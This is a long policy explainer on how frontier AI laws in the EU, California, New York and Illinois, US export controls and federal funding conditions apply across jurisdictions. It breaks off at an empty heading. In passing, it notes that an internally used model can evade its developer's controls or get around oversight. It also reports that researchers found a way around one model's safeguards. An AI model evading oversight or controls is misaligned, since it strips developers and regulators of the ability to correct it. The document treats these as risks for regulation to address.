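# Making frontier AI rules binding across several jurisdictions, and what opt-outs do to them

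## Which frontier AI rules bind whom today

Frontier AI regulation is the law that applies to companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of early December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such rules, but the United States Congress has not. A company can fall under several sets of rules at once, depending on where it has its headquarters, where it trains its models and where it sells.

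California's frontier law, SB 53, and the EU AI Act both apply to a company that has its headquarters in San Francisco, trains its models in a Canadian data center and sells access to them in France. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a developer by the computing power it used in training and makes no exception for training abroad. The EU AI Act applies because the company puts its model on the European market. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it matters once the company has users there. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer will need a disclosure statement on file before it operates a frontier model in Illinois. Canada could add its own rules,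 but none of these four laws exempts the company because it trained its models there.

A jurisdiction is a body that can make and enforce law over a territory: a country, a state within a federation, or the European Union. Its rules are binding when a breach has a legal consequence, such as a fine. Breaking a voluntary commitment has no legal consequence, though it may damage a company's reputation. An opt-out is a legal right to stay outside all or part of a common rule that still binds everyone else.

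Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. The three state statutes define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU's heavier duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and its AI Office can also designate models below that level.

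Governments can move from separate rules like these to common ones in three main ways. Under conditional funding, a higher authority pays a government only if it adopts, keeps or drops certain rules. For example, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI money for states with burdensome AI laws. Federal-state arrangements divide authority by statute. Federal law can displace state law (preemption) or set a minimum that states may exceed. Under mutual recognition, jurisdictions keep their own rules and each accepts compliance with the other's. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly contained a one-way version, under which a developer would have met one of the bill's duties by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act.

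Common rules can also weaken in three ways. Opt-outs weaken them openly and by right, as when the Council of Europe's AI convention lets each country choose how to cover private companies. Partial implementation is less visible. A government accepts the rule, then delays it, narrows it, understaffs the enforcer or never brings a case. Regulatory competition can weaken a rule before anyone adopts it, since a government that wants to attract or keep AI companies has a reason to write softer law than its neighbors.

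### The four enacted regimes

All four regimes are law, but only two apply today. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Most of California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, the date Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) gave when the governor signed it. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois's largest duties don't apply until a year later.

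| | EU AI Act, general-purpose model chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of models the AI Office designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Framework, model reports and incident reports as in California; file a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly outside audit |
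| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under a voluntary code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Start | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
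| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services handles filings | State attorney general; the state emergency management agency handles filings |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

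Older descriptions of New York's RAISE Act are now wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before the New York bill was signed, describes penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Neither is in the current text. The new article is mostly California's statute, with nearly identical definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. Illinois later used the same definitions.

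Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues from that copying that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, since frontier developers will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. This seems right for the safety framework, since one document can satisfy all three states, but it is less true of the other requirements. A company that plans around California's 15-day deadline will miss the 72-hour deadline in the other two states, and only Illinois requires an audit. New York's office can also make rules, and may consider adding reporting and publication requirements, so duties there can grow without a new statute.

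In all three states, the central duty requires a company to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it handles ten topics listed in the law. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The legislature does not set a safety standard, so the company still chooses most of what it promises, but promises that used to be voluntary are now binding. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

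Illinois also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and where it has departed from the requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This improves on self-reporting, but a finding of full compliance doesn't show that the developer's framework is strong.

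Two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate who may perform AI audits but do not require any developer to have one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026. The legislation requires auditors to register starting January 1, 2029, and an executive order of September 18 brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

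The four regimes differ most in their penalties. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, with revenue just over $500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover faces an EU ceiling of €300 million. State fines could total more than $1 million, because SB 53 does not define a single violation and an attorney general might count several. No court has settled the question.

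In all three states, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report with each new model and disclose critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses name only large frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted Illinois penalties in the same terms. A developer below the revenue threshold that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face its fine, though another statute might apply. Under the definition of a binding rule given above, these duties are therefore only doubtfully binding on smaller developers.

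New York and Illinois each charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of administering its law, which makes it harder for a later government to underfund the enforcer.

### What nine frameworks share, and where they part

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest comparison of these rules. It covers six state bills: SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and SB 1047, the tougher California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It also covers the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a model framework that the AI company Anthropic proposed to legislators.

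Four measures recur in all nine:

- a written safety and security framework;
- publication of that framework, often with redactions;
- an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities;
- steps to reduce the risks that the assessment finds.

The differences concern what the rules cover. CSIS groups them under four heads.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers. SB 1047 would also have put duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters.

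The EU's threshold is lower than SB 53's and more flexible. CSIS cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 as of May 2026. CSIS infers that SB 53 would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably too few, because the count rests on outside estimates, whereas a company has to apply the statute to its own records, including the computing it used for reinforcement learning.

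The American bills cover the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or commits cyberattacks or serious crimes with little human control. Most add the risk of losing control over the model itself. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

The three enacted state laws count a single incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU's list of serious incidents includes one death, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.

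Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, and nobody has yet been harmed. Under the EU code, this looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company should report within five days. Under the three state laws, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the same company may not have to report it.

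The nine documents have much in common, but only three are enacted statutes, and the EU code is voluntary, although the AI Act behind it is binding. CSIS attributes the similarity more to shared authorship than to European influence, since many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on several of the texts between 2023 and 2025. For example, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who supported SB 1047, later chaired a working group on the EU code. Industry had mostly adopted the shared measures already, and CSIS calls them a minimum common denominator. Tougher measures tended to be dropped before enactment. Mandatory shutdown powers disappeared after SB 1047. Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the requirement was removed from both, and only Illinois has passed one.

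So a drafter of common rules starts with broad agreement on procedure and would have to negotiate nearly everything about scope. (Two details in the CSIS study need correcting against the statutes: it gives Illinois a typical reporting deadline of 15 days, where the enacted text has 72 hours, and it has SB 53 applying from January 2027, a year late.)

### Commitments without legal force

Much of what governments and companies describe as frontier AI governance binds nobody. The best-known example is the Seoul commitments, which twenty leading AI companies signed in May 2024 and which carry no penalty. CSIS cites a tracker of how well companies have kept them, on which Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. California's legislature justified SB 53 on similar grounds, finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but that not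 all reported consistently or in enough detail.

Federal testing of models before release is also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, the White House briefly explored a government review of the most capable systems before release. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework for early access. The federal government does have other tools that are binding, such as export controls, which CSIS reports it used on June 12 to block non-citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That order covered particular models and did not create a standing rule that every developer could read in advance.

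Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage than any of these. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. For now, the plan creates no duty for any government or developer.

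The United States has no federal frontier AI statute in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The party's plans for AI are unsettled, but Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal frontier bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may advance it without its Republican co-author.

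## Choosing what the rules attach to: the company, the computers or the market

Every frontier AI rule needs some fact that brings a developer under a jurisdiction's law. Drafters can attach duties to where the company is based, the data center where it trains its models, the supply of chips, the sale of a model, or the company's own use of it.

| Link | What it catches | Evidence a regulator needs | How a developer can lawfully fall outside it |
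|---|---|---|---|
| Seat of the company or its ultimate parent | The company's work anywhere, including unreleased models | Records of ownership and control | Move the parent company, or leave the training to a company it does not control |
| Data center | Training on the territory, whoever orders it | Chip counts, power use, customers' identities | Train abroad, or spread the work over several sites |
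| Chip supply | Anyone who needs the controlled chips, in any country | Sales records and checks on the data center's customers | Use other chips, stay under the quantity limit, or rent where the rule covers only shipments |
| Sale or release | Any developer with users in the territory | Public offers, contracts, users' locations | Withhold the model from that market |
| Internal use | Models that the company runs for its own work | The company's own assessments and logs, and reports from staff | Stay under the size test |

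### The company's seat

Regulators can enforce a seat-based rule most easily, because the company's executives, assets and records are within their reach. Its weakness is that a company can move its seat, although this doesn't show that companies do so to escape regulation.

US chip controls contain a strict version. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes a license requirement, dating from November 2023, for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer operates elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Until November 2026, however, it could rent time on chips that an unrelated company had bought. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company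 that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. (US authorities are separately investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.)

California's SB 53 doesn't specify a territorial link, but New York's RAISE Act has an express territorial limit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests this limit could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that courts use to strike down state laws that unduly burden trade with other states.

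Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. New York's text supports that reading fairly directly. California's SB 53 has the widest reach as written because it states no geographic limit, so a court would have to supply one. California would have its strongest case against companies with staff or customers in the state, and applying the law to other companies may be harder to defend.

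### Data centers and chips

A rule attached to a data center covers anyone who trains models there, including foreign companies. Frontier training needs so much equipment and power that a developer would struggle to hide it. But power records show only that someone ran a very large computing job, not which model it produced or what that model can do.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed building a whole regime on computing power. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before starting. Auditors would receive anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers. They might also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run.

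Companies would have an incentive to comply because those that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. A "Secure Chips Agreement" between countries would bar exports of advanced chips to any state without a certified regulatory regime. Belfield's main argument for feasibility is that the chip supply chain is so concentrated. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods under international supply controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

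The closest existing rule is narrower and has a different purpose. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against renting advanced chips to companies from China and certain other countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule therefore depends on the supply of the chips, the use of the data center and where the customer is based.

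The duty continues after delivery, so a data center that takes on a restricted customer two years after buying the chips needs US authorization at that point. Exporters are expected to keep records of the data center's checks on who owns its customers. If the data center won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 750 of them would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations. A restricted customer that stayed under the limit at one data center therefore could not train a frontier model there in any useful time. Renting the same amount from several unconnected operators would be lawful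 because the rule adds capacity together only across data centers that share resources or workloads, but it would be much less practical.

The rule does not require anyone to evaluate a model, so it shows that chip controls can follow computing power across borders, but not that they can impose safety duties. It also shows how vulnerable a chip-based regime would be to policy changes in the exporting country. The same document rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its control on model weights, which the government had never enforced.

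### Sale and internal use

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which Article 3 defines as first making a model available on the Union market. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free of charge. The Act's preamble adds that a model built into the developer's own product counts as placed on the market. It excludes a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

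Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, spends six months using it to write code and design a successor, and sells only the successor. The January model may never come under the EU AI Act's duties. A regulator could argue that it was essential to the later product, but the Act's wording doesn't settle the question. The Act does require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the compute threshold, which can happen before release, but it defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. A model used only internally still poses risks, because thieves can copy it and it can evade its developer's controls.

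SB 53 attaches some duties to a model's release and others to its internal use. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a developer must publish a model report only when it "deploys" a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. A large developer's safety framework must also cover extensive internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois will also require regular summaries, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

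So California would learn about the January model if its developer is large. The public probably would not, because the summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The duty covers "any assessment" the developer makes, so a company that assesses its internal models lightly has little to send. SB 53 gives the state no power to run its own tests on the model. Whistleblowers are the main independent check, and the law protects employees responsible for managing the relevant risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation.

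Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to mimic a larger one, widens the gap in sale-based duties. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final act left them out, as MultiState notes. A developer could keep the large model inside the company and sell a distilled version trained with less than 10^26 operations. It would then owe no model report for either, because it never deployed the large model and the distilled one is not a frontier model.

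### Thresholds and the ways under them

A compute threshold is a proxy for how dangerous a model might be. Regulators would rather measure capabilities directly, but they often learn of these only after training, whereas a developer can estimate its compute in advance. The threshold also exempts most small companies, because few can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Revenue tests also protect small companies, by reserving the more expensive duties for companies that can pay for them.

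**Splitting companies.** A company can't avoid the rules for "large" developers by moving training into a subsidiary, because the revenue test covers the whole corporate group. A truly independent company is tested on its own revenue. A startup that has raised $5 billion from minority investors but had no sales last year is therefore not a "large" developer, however powerful its model. If it also keeps the model for itself, California does not require a framework, model report or internal-use summary from it, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that a federal discussion draft from June 2026 sets a revenue floor of $50 million for all frontier developers. That floor would exempt the startup from incident reporting too.

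**Building on another company's model.** A developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its own training into stages, since later fine-tuning counts toward the total. But the definition of a frontier developer is based on the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company buys it and adds another 6 × 10^25. The finished model is above the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer. A court might reject that reading if the companies had planned the division together. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover modifications more directly. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right once its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

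Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses models it once would have caught. Belfield concedes that major algorithmic advances, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for compute-based rules. SB 53 counts only training compute, so its threshold doesn't reflect any capability a developer gains by giving a finished model more compute to work with.

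The threshold can also become too broad. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and many of those will be well behind the frontier. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, considering among other things whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. The EU can designate individual models below its threshold, which is faster and better suited to models trained efficiently but gives developers less certainty.

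### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use and Mythos went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

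The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the researchers' finding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software vulnerabilities.

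The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If a rule depends on a fact that the company cannot check, the company may have to treat everyone as covered.

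The legal authority for the letter was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

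The larger difficulty is that users send requests to Anthropic's servers and do not receive a copy of the model. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, is not an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. The vote suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The November chip rule is somewhat safer legally, because it attaches the license to physical chips and treats renting them as a forbidden use.

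Commerce let selected US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the whole order on June 30, after 18 days. By then, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

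The government also influenced a company that had not received the letter. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to vetted partners. A single government can therefore control worldwide access very quickly through a company on its territory, and users elsewhere had no say in the order.

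### One developer, five links

A San Francisco developer with $2 billion in revenue could move its training from Texas to Malaysia while keeping its staff in California and its customers in New York and France.

If a company moves its training from Texas to Malaysia, rules attached to where the company is based still apply, and California's attorney general can still sue it. A rule attached to training sites in Texas would no longer cover it. Malaysia could regulate the training instead, and its trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures might reveal that a frontier model is being trained, but not whether the model is dangerous.

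Rules attached to chips still apply when the company goes abroad. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but it has an exemption for buyers with US headquarters. The exemption requires monthly reports on the chips' destination, quantity and performance, and on the parties involved. Washington would therefore know roughly how much computing power the developer had in Malaysia, but it would gain no new authority over the model.

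Rules that attach to sales also still apply, because the developer continues to offer its models in New York and France. SB 53's duties on internal use apply too, because they don't depend on where the computers are.

A developer that moves its training elsewhere escapes only the rules that attach to data centers. If it also keeps its next model for internal use, the EU's duties may never start for that model, and New York's law does not cover it unless someone develops or runs it in that state. California's framework and confidential summaries then become the main safeguard. If the developer also moved its headquarters and staff out of California, the state's claim to regulate it would be much weaker, and only chip controls would be left for the unreleased model.

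### Which combinations leave the smallest gap

Most legislatures would probably do best to cover a developer if its ultimate parent company is in their jurisdiction or if it offers models to users there, with duties that begin during training. The first test covers models that domestic developers use only internally, and the second covers foreign companies that want local customers. Regulators could use data center and chip records as evidence, so they would not have to rely wholly on what a developer reports about its own compute.

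Duties based on where a company has its seat cause the least conflict, because each government regulates its own companies. Duties based on sales overlap, so a developer with users in ten jurisdictions may have to file ten sets of reports. US states that impose them also risk constitutional challenges. The conflict is greatest when a government relies on local sales of one product to demand information about a foreign company's unreleased model, which the developer's home government may regard as a national security secret. SB 53 already lets developers redact published documents to protect US national security, and a European regulator could face the same objection. Leaving internal use mainly to the home jurisdiction would be more workable, provided that jurisdiction has a law covering it.

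If it has none, a developer that sells nothing abroad escapes both tests. Only chip controls can reach such a developer, and they strain diplomatic relations the most. The November rule makes foreign data centers seek American permission when their customers change, and Commerce has raised the possibility of import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Few other governments control enough of the chip supply to do the same.

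## Attaching rules to money: the legal tests and the design choices

Congress can regulate AI companies itself, but it cannot order West Virginia's legislature to pass a frontier AI law or forbid it from passing one. It can offer the state money on the condition that the state passes such a law, or that it doesn't. The same legal tests apply to both kinds of grant.

### Why Congress may pay for what it may not order

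The ban on ordering states to legislate rests partly on accountability. Chief Justice John Roberts explained the reasoning in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*) (Supreme Court, 2012), a dispute over Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. When federal officials direct a state to regulate, state officials may take the blame for a policy they didn't choose. When a state chooses to accept a grant, its voters can hold its officials accountable for that choice. This only works if the state could realistically have refused, so much of the law on funding conditions concerns whether the state knew the terms and was free to decline them.

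The leading case concerns beer. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy beer of up to 3.2% alcohol. In 1984 Congress told the transportation secretary to withhold part of the highway money of any state with a drinking age below 21, and South Dakota sued. In the Supreme Court's *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), seven of the nine justices upheld the law, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist set out the conditions that such a grant must meet:

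1. The spending must serve the general welfare. Courts mostly leave that judgment to Congress.
2. Congress must state the condition unambiguously, so that a state can choose knowingly.
3. The condition must relate to the federal interest in the program. A presidential commission had found that young people drove to neighboring states with lower drinking ages, which gave them an incentive to drink and drive. The drinking age therefore affected road safety, one of the main purposes of highway money.
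4. The condition must not induce the state to do something unconstitutional, such as inflicting cruel and unusual punishment. Raising a drinking age violates nobody's rights.
5. The offer must not be so coercive that pressure turns into compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose 5% of certain highway grants, which Rehnquist called "relatively mild encouragement".

The fourth test allows Congress to pay for a result that it could not command. The justices upheld the drinking-age condition without deciding whether Congress could have set a national drinking age directly.

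The Supreme Court has never used the third test to strike down a condition for being too loosely related to the spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wanted a stricter rule. In her dissent, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*, she accepted that Congress could insist on safe highways in return for highway money, but not on changes to other parts of a state's social and economic life that are only remotely connected to highways. Her test would make it very hard to tie broadband money to AI laws, though it is at least arguable that the majority's test would allow it.

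The second test comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), which compared a funding law to a contract, whose terms a state cannot accept if it cannot tell what they are. Pennsylvania had received about $1.6 million in 1976 under a federal law on services for people with developmental disabilities. One section listed congressional "findings", including that these people had a right to appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting. A lower court read this as a duty the state had to meet at its own expense. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because Congress had written "as a condition" into other sections but not this one. So a preamble declaring that states should protect the public from catastrophic AI risk would bind nobody. The drafter has to put the duty in the operative text, call it a condition and attach a consequence.

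A contract also binds only those who agree to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court refused in *Landor* (2026) to hold prison officers personally liable for damages under a funding law because the state, not the officers, had accepted the money. A grant to West Virginia would therefore not, by itself, impose duties on OpenAI or Anthropic. Congress would have to make the grant conditional on the state passing a law that imposes them.

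*NFIB* is the only case in which the Supreme Court has found a funding condition unconstitutionally coercive. The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid to everyone under 65 with an income below 133% of the federal poverty line. A state that refused could lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money. Medicaid made up more than 20% of the average state's budget, and the federal government paid at least half of that. Chief Justice Roberts therefore put the threatened loss at over 10% of a state's whole budget and called it "a gun to the head".

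Besides the problem of size, states had built their Medicaid systems over decades, and Roberts considered the expansion in substance a new program that they could not have foreseen when they joined the old one. Seven justices, in two separate opinions, found the threat unconstitutional, but Roberts declined to say where encouragement ends and coercion begins. In the closing passages, reprinted in Teaching American History's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, he chose a narrow remedy that let Congress deny the new money to states that refused the expansion but not take away their existing Medicaid money.

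### The attempt to use broadband money

In 2021, Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) to bring fast internet to places without it. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for BEAD money not needed to build networks, an estimated $21 billion. That much is left over because the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, rewrote the program in June 2025 to favor cheaper technology and withdrew its approval for other uses, such as digital literacy classes.

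In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) thought the administration would probably target two frontier AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, although the signed order named only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A leaked draft of the order had criticized SB 53 by name.

The most detailed legal analysis is by McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*. It appeared in January, before Commerce had published the conditions. (McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws.)

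The administration's best argument rests on the statute's breadth. NTIA may approve a state's plan only if the proposed use of funds is "in the public interest" and serves the purposes of the act, and the permitted uses include anything the agency head finds necessary for the program's goals. AI services create demand for fast connections, so state laws that hold those services back could leave subsidized networks with fewer paying customers. A state that keeps its AI law would lose only the leftover money, not the money for its network, and it would know the condition before deciding. On this view, the arrangement is much like the drinking-age law.

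McGrail answers that Congress had already decided how to divide the money, using a formula based on how many locations in each state lack service. NTIA reviews each state's spending plan, and if a state fails to use its share, the agency has to redistribute the money under the same formula. If NTIA could refuse a state its share because of an unrelated law, it could override the formula whenever it liked. The demand theory also has no obvious limit. Under it, NTIA could withhold broadband money from states that restrict cryptocurrency, since blockchain applications need fast networks too.

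The states seem to have the stronger argument. The demand theory is especially weak for frontier AI laws, because it is hard to see how making a few developers publish safety documents would reduce household demand for broadband in West Virginia.

If a court found the statute ambiguous, the states would probably still win on the merits. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim power over a matter of vast economic and political significance, and the BEAD statute doesn't mention AI. The clear-notice rule also favors the states. Commerce could publish precise conditions, but the appeals courts disagree about whether an agency's rules can give the notice that a statute lacks. The Congressional Research Service describes rulings on a pandemic relief law that barred states from using federal money to "indirectly offset" tax cuts. The Fifth Circuit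 held that later regulations could not cure the law's ambiguity. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that regulations can sometimes fill gaps, but only where the statute contains a condition that a state could identify. The BEAD statute contains no AI condition, so NTIA would have trouble under either approach.

Relatedness is a closer question, but McGrail expects courts to decide it the same way they decide the statutory question. A judge who accepts that supporting AI demand is one of BEAD's purposes has already accepted that the condition is related to the program. One advantage for the states is that most of the conditions lower courts have found unrelated came from agencies, not Congress.

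McGrail thinks the sums are too small to coerce the states, while Bullock considers the coercion argument at least plausible. McGrail is probably right about size, but the states have a better argument about timing. NTIA allocated the money in June 2023 and had approved the final plans of Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada before anyone attached an AI condition. In *NFIB*, Roberts objected to surprising states with new terms after they had joined a program. But states had relied on Medicaid for decades, while many had barely begun to spend their broadband money.

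All five *Dole* tests assume that Congress wrote the condition. Here the president wrote it, and an agency can add conditions only if Congress has given it that power. Spencer (2021) argues that courts should limit executive conditions more strictly than congressional ones, because the executive could otherwise use its delegated powers to get around *Dole*. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) reports that such disputes, once rare, have become routine under the Trump administration. In one, the Transportation Department required grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled in November 2025 that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause, the part of the Constitution that lets Congress spend for the general welfare.

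### Getting a court to decide

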